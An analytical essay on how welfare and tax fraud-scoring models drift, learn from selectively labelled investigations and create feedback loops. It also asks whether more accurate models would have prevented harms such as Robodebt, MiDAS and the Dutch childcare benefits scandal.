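Suppose an agency's model gives high scores to people with several employers because their payroll reports used to be unreliable. Employers then start reporting wages weekly, and errors in those reports become rare. Meanwhile, more claimants start to earn undeclared money through a delivery app, which none of the model's features record. Each year the agency checks a random sample of claims at every score.

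| Score | Claims found wrong in year 1 | Claims found wrong in year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| About 0.3 | 30% | 31% |
| About 0.6 | 61% | 35% |

By year 3, a score of 0.6 means little more than a score of 0.3. If the agency checked only claims the model flagged, it would miss half of this change, because it would not see that low scores had become too low. It also needs a fairly large sample, because with 400 claims at a score of 0.1, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

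Poor calibration does not always change whom an agency investigates. If every score is twice as high as it should be, the same 1,000 people are still at the top. But a letter giving Ruth's risk as 0.55 would be wrong, since the real figure would be about 0.28. Rotterdam's model probably had this fault from the start, because half of its training cases were labelled "yes" but only a fifth of real recipients had broken a rule.

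DWP sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it has the data to measure calibration. The headline figure it publishes is how many times better the model is than random checks, which can hide drift. A model that finds fraud in 30% of flagged requests when random checks find it in 10% is three times better, but so is a model that finds it in 15% when random checks find it in 5%. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's entry in the government's algorithm register, DWP commits to retraining the model if its performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. DWP withholds the data and the type of model from the entry.

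Retraining fixes drift only if the new labels are sound, and it also limits how long an audit remains valid. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and about 30% of the variables changed between the first version and the last. The reporters tested only the last version, so earlier ones may have treated some groups differently.

Rules also become outdated, but the resulting errors are usually easier to find and correct. In the simplified income test used for Owen, a claimant can earn $104 a fortnight before the benefit falls. Suppose Parliament raises this to $200. Until a programmer changes the threshold, a claimant who earns $180 loses $38 a fortnight that she should keep. The agency knows when the law changed, can correct one line of code, and can calculate what it owes everyone affected.

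A learned model has no such line to correct. Its training data still include people who earned $180, didn't report it and were labeled "yes", although someone who did the same now would owe nothing. Developers have to either relabel the old cases under the new law, which requires detailed files, or wait for enough new investigations.

Rules are harder to keep up to date when working life changes than when the law changes, because there is no new statute to prompt an update. Income averaging, for example, became less accurate as Australian governments encouraged casual work. A rule engine doesn't produce an error rate that would show this, so an agency has to compare the engine's results with payslips, much as it would test a model.

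Old scoring rules can also remain in use after they are officially retired. Dutch municipalities used a fraud scorecard that was phased out nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities had continued to use other software containing the same scoring formula.

Even when a rule is current, out-of-date data can produce wrong payments. Many Swedish parents who apply for parental allowance confirm an old income figure that is no longer correct, and the Social Insurance Agency does only limited checks. The Swedish National Audit Office estimates in *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) that this leads to about 40,000 underpayments a year. To prevent them, the agency needs to check parents' current income before it calculates the benefit. Retraining a fraud model would not help these parents.

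## Fraud models that learn from past investigations

A benefits agency finds out whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Its records therefore depend on where investigators looked as well as on what claimants did. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), this problem of selective labels is known as verification bias in medicine, where doctors tend to order the definitive test only for some patients, often those they already suspect of having the disease.

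Suppose an agency has 2,000 claimants with irregular pay and 8,000 with steady pay, and it has overpaid one in ten people in each group. Investigators distrust irregular pay, so they check 500 people with irregular pay and 200 with steady pay. They find 50 overpayments in the first group and 20 in the second. A developer who treats every unchecked claim as correct will conclude that overpayments are ten times as common among people with irregular pay (2.5% against 0.25%).

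A more careful developer would leave out the unchecked claims and get the right answer, 10% for both groups. But this works only if investigators chose people at random within each group. If they chose people who sounded evasive on the phone, perhaps 30% of the checked claims were wrong, and the developer can't correct for that because no field in the data records tone of voice. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols. The agency wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a claim with features X is wrong, but the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that such a claim is wrong given that an official decided to check it.

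### Two districts with the same fraud rate

The problem can grow if an agency retrains its model on its own results. The agency uses the model to choose whom to check, and developers use the labels from those checks to fit the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such loops, notes that their effects may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time.

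In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out where such a loop leads. They studied police patrols, but the same mathematics applies to benefit checks in two districts, North and South. Each past find can be represented as a ball in an urn, red for North and black for South. To decide where to check next, the agency draws a ball at random and puts it back. If the check finds something, the agency adds another ball of the same colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.

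Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black balls for South, the true rate of fraud is 5% in both districts, and the agency makes 1,000 checks a year. On average, the agency finds 30 cases from 600 checks in North and 20 from 400 in South. The urn then holds 90 red and 60 black balls, which is still 60 to 40. If North has a share *p* of the balls, it gets on average a share *p* of the checks and, because the fraud rates are equal, a share *p* of the new cases, so the expected split does not move back toward even.

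In any single run, chance moves the split up or down before it settles. North's long-run share of the checks is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts, here Beta(60, 40), which has a mean of 60% and mostly gives values between 50% and 70%. If the urn had started with only 6 red balls and 4 black ones, the mean would still be 60%, but South would have a one-in-four chance of ending up with most of the checks. The long-run split depends on the starting record and chance, even though fraud is equally common in both places.

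Agencies often check the cases with the highest scores instead of choosing cases at random. The table compares the urn model with a policy of sending every check to the district where past checks have found more cases of fraud.

| End of year | Finds on record, checks in proportion (average) | Finds on record, all checks to the leader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | North 60, South 40 | North 60, South 40 |
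| 1 | North 90, South 60 | North 110, South 40 |
| 2 | North 120, South 80 | North 160, South 40 |
| 5 | North 210, South 140 | North 310, South 40 |

Under the second policy, nobody checks South again. If the agency trains its model on the last three years of data, South disappears from the training data after year 3.

When the true rates differ, even the proportional urn eventually sends every check to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. But the shift can be very slow. If South's true rate were 5.5% and North's 5%, South would need about 130,000 checks across both districts, or 130 years, to draw level with North. The shift is much faster if the agency discards old data. If it trained only on the previous year's finds, the odds of a check going to South rather than North would grow by a tenth each year. Ignoring random variation,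 South would overtake North in the fifth year and receive 90% of the checks after about 28 years.

### What the urn leaves out

In the model, the agency keeps only a count of the frauds it finds, and it learns of fraud only through its own checks. Each check finds fraud at the district's true rate, which never changes. Real agencies also receive tip-offs. Ensign and colleagues show that these weaken the loop without removing it. By their formula, if two districts have true rates of 5% and 10% and accurate tip-offs count as much as checks, the district with the higher rate ends up with 73% of the checks, although it has 67% of the fraud.

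True fraud rates can also change. Heavy checking in North might deter fraud there, so investigators would find less of it and some checks would move back to South. It might also deter honest people from applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which a group that fares badly under a system stops applying and may disappear from the pool of candidates.

Ensign and colleagues think checks should be proportional to the true rates. An agency that sent every check to the worse district would find the most cases as long as the rates stayed the same, but it would have no way to notice if they changed.

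They correct for this by discarding some of the finds. If North gets 60% of the checks, the agency keeps each find from North with a probability of 40% and each find from South with a probability of 60%. The 30 finds in North and 20 in South then add 12 balls of each colour on average, and the split moves towards even. Weighting each find by the inverse of its district's share of the checks has the same effect without discarding data. Neither method helps with a district that gets no checks, and both may fail if investigators don't find fraud at its true rate.

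Dividing finds by checks would also show that the rate is 5% in both districts. A fraud model fitted to the "yes" and "no" results of past investigations does roughly this, so the proportional urn describes police software that counts crimes better than it describes such a model. The model can still keep underestimating the rate in one district. Suppose an agency makes only 20 early checks in South. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that it finds nothing. The model then gives South low scores, and the agency stops checking there and never discovers the mistake. If the model instead scores South too high, the agency checks more there, and the results correct the score.

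### The Oakland simulation

The best-known demonstration of the loop is also about policing. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, through an algorithm that PredPol, a vendor of predictive policing software, had published. They compared the results with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

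Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent police back to those two areas in 2011, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity came from the old records alone, since that part of the simulation involved no feedback.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The algorithm's crime predictions became increasingly concentrated in the targeted areas. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but doesn't measure how much more they find. The news outlet The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

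Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that she chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. She added that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, since targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative.

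Ensign and colleagues later used the Oakland data to test their correction in a simulation with two districts, where the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols. PredPol's algorithm fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at that share. With the corrected input, it stayed around 56.7%, though the results were still noisy.

### Little evidence from live systems

Nearly all the evidence for this loop in welfare and tax enforcement comes from models and simulations. To observe it in practice, a researcher would need results from several rounds of retraining, along with random checks from the same years to show the true rates. None of the best-documented systems has both.

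Reporters could test only one yearly version of Rotterdam's model. Sweden had used its model for sick-child benefit since 2013, according to Computer Weekly, but the available comparison with random checks covers only 2017. The Swedish agency refused to disclose whether it trained its models on random samples, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. These cases show that models can select groups unequally, but not that the inequality grew because the models learned from the results of checks they had prompted.

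The IRS avoids this feedback loop in one of its main audit selection systems. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study with co-authors at the IRS, explains that the agency's Discriminant Function system scores tax returns using a model trained on random research audits, not on the results of ordinary audits.

This may not hold for newer models. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, a May 2025 report by the agency's watchdog, TIGTA, made three recommendations. The IRS agreed with all three, but made two subject to staffing and expected Treasury guidance on AI. If the IRS trains models on the results of the audits they select, it will create the feedback loop and will need its random audits to detect any harm.

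Henderson and colleagues simulated something close to this with real audit data from 2006 to 2014. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. One version always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, then retrained on what it found. It didn't run away like the urn. It recovered more money than any other method, probably because the data were noisy enough that it kept selecting varied returns by accident. But its estimate of total underpaid tax was off by 16.4% on average. The researchers warn that accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

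### Labels that depend on the investigator

Even a complete set of labels can be distorted, because "fraud found" is an official's judgement. Suppose investigators check 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 100 people hid wages and another 100 reported them a week late. The investigators record fraud for everyone who hid wages, and for 80% of the late reporters in one group but 30% in the other. The data contain 180 frauds in one group and 130 in the other, although the two groups behaved identically.

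Checking people at random would not solve this, since it changes who gets checked and not how investigators judge them.

In Amsterdam, more than half of the past cases used to train a welfare model called Smart Check had the label "investigation worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. A model trained on it learns to predict which applications caseworkers would consider worth investigating, and these may not be the applications that have something wrong with them.

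The case of the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, shows how hard it is to separate students' behaviour from officials' judgement of it. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO officials visited almost 27,000 students to check where they lived and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). That 37% is the rate at which officials made accusations, not their success rate at finding fraud. Journalists interviewed lawyers representing 376 accused students, 97% of whom had ethnic minority roots. Students who hire lawyers may not be typical, but a later study by Algorithm Audit found that students with a non-European background were overrepresented at every step of the checks (NL Times). Since DUO's risk profile sent officials to these students more often, that finding alone doesn't prove that officials also judged them more harshly.

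Investigators can also miss wrongdoing. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the IRS adjusts the results of its research audits for underpayments that examiners missed. The adjustment raises the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the IRS had not analysed why so much goes undetected. If examiners miss more on complicated business returns than on simple ones, a model trained on their findings will treat complicated returns as safer than they are.

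An agency can test its labels by giving two investigators the same files, with names removed, to review separately. This doubles the work on those files and shows where the investigators disagree, but it doesn't reveal mistakes they both make.

### Random audits and exploration

The direct remedy for selective labels is to check some people at random. The IRS's research programme has audited about 15,000 returns a year. It groups taxpayers by income and claimed credits, and samples each group. The British government reviews a random sample of benefit claims every year to estimate fraud and error. These samples can reveal problems among people an agency's targeted checks would never reach.

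The burden of random audits falls largely on people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of random audits led to a change of less than $200, compared with 36.5% of audits the algorithm aimed at the highest predicted underpayments. The IRS has been doing fewer research audits and has faced pressure to cut them further.

A cheaper option is exploration, reserving a small share of checks for people the model would not have chosen. The table gives results from the same simulation, averaged over 20 runs. The "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimation error across runs.

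| How the algorithm chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 |
| 10% at random, the rest by highest prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 |
| Lottery with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 |

Reserving 10% of audits cut the average error by more than half. It reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The weighted lottery had almost no error on average, because the researchers knew each return's chance of selection and could correct for it. But a single run could easily be off by 30%, a serious drawback for an agency that gets only one run.

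A benefits agency might make 1,000 targeted checks a year and find wrong claims in 30% of them, compared with 10% for random checks. If it made 100 of those checks random instead, it would find 280 wrong claims rather than 300 and check 20 more honest people. In return, it would learn the overall rate of wrong claims to within about six percentage points. That estimate is too rough for comparing small groups, so the agency would have to combine several years of results to do that, and the rates may have changed in that time.

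Old results are a particular problem for fraud models. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) concludes that past labels and current scores can't guarantee anything useful about an automated decision if there is no limit on how outcomes among unchecked cases may have changed. Recent, representative random audits can support a guarantee if the agency also states in advance how much change it will assume. Delayed audit results can rule out automation that would otherwise be acceptable.

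An agency also has to keep its random sample random. GAO's *Tax Gap* found that the IRS was using AI models to select research audits, and that its controls did not fully match key accountability practices. Selecting audits with a model can make the sample more efficient, as the weighted lottery does, but only if every return has a known chance of selection above zero. Otherwise the feedback loop could affect the data meant to detect it.

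After the DUO scandal, the Dutch education minister suspended the risk profile and had home visits chosen at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Random selection stops the profile from directing suspicion at particular students, but it also leads to more visits to students who have followed the rules.

### Getting more from old data

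Some researchers try to correct for selective labels without new audits. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officials. Suppose an agency randomly assigns files to two officials, one who investigates 10% of them and another who investigates 30%. The stricter official's additional investigations show what kinds of cases the other leaves unexamined. The method provides no information about files that neither would investigate, and according to the paper, exact answers require overly strong assumptions.

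*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* instead proposes to trust officials where they consistently agree. If nobody ever investigates a certain kind of claim, the model treats those claims as sound. That is sensible when the officials are right, but if they have always overlooked high earners, for example, the model will too.

Developers can also reweight the training data so that some cases count more than others. Lighthouse Reports followed an attempt to do this in Amsterdam, where the first version of Smart Check was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then gave more weight to "investigation worthy" cases involving Western nationals and less to those involving non-Western nationals, and did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. In tests on earlier applications,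 most of the difference disappeared.

The city tried the reweighted model on all incoming applications between June and August 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city had claimed in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model could judge this better than staff. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

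Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting is attractive because it takes little effort, but it only changes the weight given to information an agency already has. Amsterdam discovered the failure by comparing the model's flags with investigators' conclusions during the pilot, and it was willing to stop.

### Fixed rules and penalty income

A fixed rule has no such feedback loop. Robodebt's income averaging produced hundreds of thousands of debts, but none of them changed the formula. Officials can create a slower loop by hand if they rewrite the rule to target the groups that produced the most findings.

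Without retraining, a bad rule stays equally bad until someone changes it. DUO's profile used the same three characteristics from 2012 to 2023 and gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students. Its unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

A bad rule can stay in place partly because it brings in money. If Michigan's agency had wrongly found that Ruth committed fraud, it could have demanded $12,000 from her. Unless she appealed, the accounts would have shown $12,000 of detected fraud. A rule that produces more false findings can therefore appear more successful, and fixing it would look like a loss. Michigan's penalty fund grew more than twentyfold in about a year under MiDAS. The fund gave officials no reason to suspect a problem, though this doesn't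 prove that they kept the automatic findings for the money.

A legislature can weaken this incentive by directing penalties to the general budget instead of the agency's own funds. The agency should also have an independent reviewer check a random sample of debts, including those where the claimant never replied, and count only confirmed debts as successes.

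## Whether more accurate models would have prevented the harm

Almost any statistical model would have estimated people's fortnightly earnings better than Robodebt's income averaging did. When the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, Anton van den Hengel blamed the scheme on "a human failure at mathematics" and said that with AI, "we'd never have had Robodebt" (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less*, 2023).

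The best argument for this view is that developers normally test a learned model on cases it hasn't seen. A team with payslips from a few thousand recipients would have compared averaged incomes with actual incomes and found that averaging was useless. A learned model could also have used evidence that averaging ignored. Owen, the hypothetical worker with a false debt of $5,824, had told the department that he earned nothing while on the benefit. If payslips showed that such reports were usually right, the model would have estimated a low probability that he owed anything.

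The department had already tested averaging. An internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a clear warning, and work on the proposal sped up anyway. *The Robodebt Tragedy* (Trewin, Fisher and Cressie, 2023) blames a lack of statistical thinking, which is fair, but the department didn't need AI to learn that its method was inaccurate.

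Paul Henman, who studies digital government at the University of Queensland, argues that Robodebt was not a failure of technology. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes Van den Hengel making much the same point, that the problem was "the policy, not the technology", and that the technology had been asked "to do something daft". This is in tension with his later claim. If software does what people tell it to do, officials who wanted a cheap way to presume debts could have used a machine-learning model for that. More AI would have prevented Robodebt only if officials had been willing to act on its results even when that meant giving up the savings.

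Henman's position has a different weakness, which is that even if the policy was at fault, the software determined how many people it reached. Clarke and colleagues treat Robodebt as a failed IT project, and Colquhoun quotes the Royal Commission's finding that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. We can't conclude much about AI in general from either position, since a policy can fail with any technology, including a very accurate one.

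It is also unclear how far Robodebt was a mistake. The Australian Government's *Government Response* says it "was not an innocent mistake", and Whiteford calls it intentional. The Royal Commission's findings on individual officials are more mixed. Two of the officials who developed the idea thought a provision of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, but it did so only in specific circumstances. The Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful.

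### What Data61 was asked

The department did eventually ask about machine learning. According to Colquhoun, Data61, part of the science agency CSIRO, warned that "such a methodology may not be possible given the data quality". The warning almost certainly came after the department had automated its debts, although Colquhoun writes that the scheme turned to automation after ruling out AI. CSIRO's reply in the Economics Legislation Committee's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2017) says the department first approached Data61 about the online system on 27 January 2017. iTnews' *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program* reports that this system had been running since September 2016 and that the approach followed many complaints.

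Data61 had three contracts, worth $145,200 in total. For the first, it spent four days reviewing the design of the online system and suggesting improvements. For the other two, between March and June 2017, it advised on a prototype for choosing which recipients to put through the system. It explained how to build and validate models from data, but did not decide the selection criteria.

A model of this kind might have spared people whose discrepancies had an obvious innocent explanation, but it would not have changed the calculation for those it selected. Van den Hengel's argument leaves out the possibility that the department could have used an excellent learned model to choose recipients and still averaged their incomes.

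### Changing one thing at a time

One way to attribute harm is to imagine changing one part of a system and nothing else, then estimate how much of the harm that would have prevented. These estimates are judgements, because nobody can rerun the schemes. They can add up to more than 100%, since two changes might each have prevented the same false debt.

The table compares Robodebt and MiDAS with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them.

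| Change | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better estimate | Far fewer false debts, but the department would still have presumed the rest without proof | Fewer flags from averaged wages, but a missing reply would still have counted as fraud | Fewer blameless parents selected, but a small error could still have cost a year's allowance |
| A human check | Little difference if staff followed the manual, a large one if they obtained payslips | Some improvement at most, because staff used the same logic trees | Little difference, because officials already reviewed the selected cases |
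| A lawful policy | No debts based only on averaging, unless Parliament had legalised it | Few fraud findings without evidence of intent | Little difference while the courts accepted full repayment |
| Working recourse | Early debts would have remained, but rulings could have stopped later ones | Fewer lasting penalties, and an earlier end to automatic findings | Little difference until the courts changed their reading of the law |

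#### Robodebt

Of these changes, the department tried only the human check. In 2017 it planned to replace its automated first letters with manual checks of matched records, according to iTnews. But officers could still use averaged income when a recipient didn't respond, which is how Deanna Amato got her false debt. A check would have helped much more if officers had obtained pay records. InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats ‘not troubled’ by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022) reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes made this point at a hearing, when she disputed that averaging was a last resort for a department that could have contacted employers.

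A lawful policy looks like the most powerful change, but the government could have made the policy lawful either by dropping averaging or by asking Parliament to permit it. If Parliament had agreed, Owen would have owed the same $5,824 and had no legal argument against it.

Better legal advice would not have been enough either, because officials had known since 2014 that averaging lacked legal authority. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Mark Withnell, a senior official who knew of this advice, had "engaged in deliberate conduct designed to mislead Cabinet", and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later concluded that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. This makes the advice harder to hide, though ministers can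 still ignore it.

Effective recourse would have come too late for the first recipients. But in the Commission's view, it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. If the department had applied the tribunal's early rulings to everyone, it could have ended income averaging more than two years earlier.

#### MiDAS

Several faults in MiDAS could each produce a false fraud finding, so correcting one would have left the others. If MiDAS had used accurate weekly wages, it would not have flagged Ruth. But even then, if her employer had wrongly reported that she quit, MiDAS could still have sent a questionnaire to an old address and treated her failure to reply as fraud.

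Following Michigan's law, which required intent for a finding of fraud, would have prevented the most harm. A machine learning model might have estimated how often people with similar records turned out to have lied, but it could not have determined intent from a wage report. A claimant's resemblance to past liars would be poor evidence that she had lied.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

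The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents later had to show they had paid the full cost, including their own contribution. Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €12,000 and gets an allowance of €10,000, but can prove payments of only €11,500. If the allowance were reduced in proportion to the unproven payments, she would repay about €417. The authority instead read the law as denying her any allowance for that year, so she owed the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

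From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to select childcare benefit applications for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials reviewing an application were not told why it had a high score. Many other families came under suspicion without the model, for example because the authority was investigating their childcare agency. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

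Greater accuracy reduces harm only if the agency responds proportionately to the errors it finds. In this scheme, a model that was better at finding applications with any error could have made things worse, because it would have flagged more parents with small errors, and officials would have made them repay everything.

### What accuracy can do

A model's accuracy matters a good deal when an agency uses it only to select claims for checking. The table shows how different improvements to a model affect its precision when 20,000 of a million claims (2%) are fraudulent.

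| Share of fraud detected | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 5% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 20,000 | 49,000 | 29% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 16,000 | 24,500 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 16,000 | 1,960 | 89% |

Catching every fraud barely improves precision, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1. Halving the false-positive rate spares 24,500 honest people a check and, at half an hour per check, saves officials about 12,000 hours. This benefit is substantial, and critics of these models shouldn't dismiss it.

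The same numbers are a reason not to rely on the model alone. The false-positive rate in the last row is 25 times lower than in the first, but the agency would still falsely accuse nearly 2,000 people if it treated every flag as a finding of fraud. To get 99% of its accusations right, it would need a model that wrongly flagged only about one honest claimant in 6,000.

Results from Britain's housing benefit reviews are within the range of the table's weaker models. The Department for Work and Pensions used an automated system to flag high-risk claims for local councils to review. In June 2024 The Guardian reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. In a pilot, 64% of the high-risk claims had involved a wrong payment. Over the next three years the share was between 34% and 37%, so about two-thirds of the reviews, affecting more than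 200,000 people, were of correct claims.

These reviews looked for honest errors as well as fraud, and the two together are more common than the 2% in the example, so the figures are not directly comparable. The gap between the pilot and later years is more informative. An official who approved the system based on the pilot would have expected about one in three reviews to be wasted, but two in three were.

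### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam made one of the most careful attempts to build an accurate and fair welfare model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in June 2025. The city designed the model, Smart Check, to flag applications that a caseworker should investigate before approving them. The city hoped to do fewer investigations, find more problems and treat applicants more equally.

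Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that people can read. Like a gradient-boosted model, it was built from small decision trees, but the trees for each fact combined into a single curve. An official could see from the curve for assets how many points each amount added to or subtracted from the score. The model used 15 facts, including assets, previous benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out age, gender and nationality, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

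The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. The council opposed the project and objected to the city treating applicants as suspects. Improving the model could not have resolved that objection.

The city still abandoned Smart Check after the 2023 pilot, in which the reweighted model was biased against Dutch nationals and women and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing cases.

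Amsterdam's three-month pilot of one model can't show that a fair and accurate welfare model is impossible. A city with random audits and objective labels might do better than one that trained its model on caseworkers' judgements. But the result still weakens the case that better models would solve these failures, because Amsterdam devoted more time, money and goodwill to fairness than most agencies do.

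### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Van den Hengel hopes AI can do more than check claims. In LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions*, he suggests that a model could predict how a person's life would go with help such as housing or education, so that governments could spend money where it makes the most difference.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan oppose many systems that rely on predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems, and found that the same seven objections applied to all eight.

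The most fundamental objection is that an agency can't decide what to do from a good prediction alone. A model may correctly predict that a jobseeker will be unemployed for a year, but not whether a training course would help him. To avoid this problem, Van den Hengel proposes predicting the effect of help. The agency would need evidence from similar people who did and didn't receive help, ideally from an experiment, not just a large file of past cases.

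Several of the other objections have appeared in the welfare cases. The target may differ from what the agency cares about, the population may change, and changes to the model may not remove unequal treatment of groups. People also struggle to contest predictions and may change their behaviour to get a better score. The remaining objection is that some outcomes are hard to predict however much data an agency collects, because they depend on events that haven't happened yet. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

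A common reply is that officials make predictions too, and often bad ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York bail cases to simulate replacing judges' predictions with a model's. Using the model could have prevented up to 25% of crime by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. This is strong evidence that people can be much worse than a model at a well-defined prediction, although the simulation relied on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

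Fraud models also differ from the systems that Wang and colleagues criticise, because they estimate something that has already happened. An investigator can check a payslip now, but a prediction that a jobseeker will be unemployed next year can't be checked yet. The objections about wrong targets and unequal treatment still apply to fraud models, but the objection about unpredictable futures doesn't, so a fraud model is easier to defend as long as someone checks its results against evidence such as payslips.

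### Better predictions or more staff

Even a good model may not be the best use of money. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Perdomo compares the benefit of helping slightly more people with the benefit of making the model slightly more accurate. He calls the first divided by the second the prediction-access ratio. If the ratio is 5, a unit of extra capacity does as much good as five units of extra accuracy, so the agency should expand capacity unless a unit of capacity costs more than five times as much as a unit of accuracy.

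Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo applied this idea to long-term unemployment in Germany in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). They found that small improvements in accuracy are most valuable when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything about who needs help. Most models of social outcomes are between these extremes, where hiring more caseworkers can do more good than improving accuracy.

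Perdomo, Britton and colleagues had earlier studied a Wisconsin system that predicts which students will drop out of school. Using nearly ten years of data, they found that it ranked students accurately. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that schools could target help just as efficiently using information about students' schools and districts instead of individual scores.

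One reply is that an agency can't always choose between improving accuracy and adding capacity. Software costs little to copy, while each new caseworker needs a salary every year, so a modest gain in accuracy may be all the agency can afford. The comparison also changes when the agency is looking for fraud instead of people to help. The first model in the accuracy table flags 65,000 claims. Suppose staff check 10,000 of them, chosen at random.

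| Policy | Frauds found | Honest people checked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, 10,000 checks | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Half the false-positive rate, 10,000 checks | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Original model, 20,000 checks | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Doubling the staff finds more fraud than halving the false-positive rate, but it also puts 9,000 more honest people through a check. Investigating someone who has done nothing wrong can do much more damage than offering help to someone who doesn't need it usually does. A better model is therefore worth more in fraud detection than Perdomo's results on assistance suggest.

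The agency could also use its extra staff to improve each check. In Robodebt, pay records from employers would have improved accuracy more than any model of annual income could.

### What "caused by AI" can mean

People who say that AI caused a disaster may mean that the system contained AI, that the harm would not have happened without the AI, or that the harm came from a fault specific to learned models. Some of these claims can be true of a case while others are false.

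Robodebt did not use machine learning, although even one of its leading critics described its online system as a "machine-learning method" in a law journal article (Carney 2018). Automation caused much of the harm, since the department could not have averaged so many incomes by hand, but officials made the decision to treat the results as debts.

The available evidence suggests the same is true of MiDAS. If SAS's separate fraud software used a learned model to flag some claims, AI may have contributed to those cases. But the rules that treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud would have produced the same findings if the claims had been flagged some other way.

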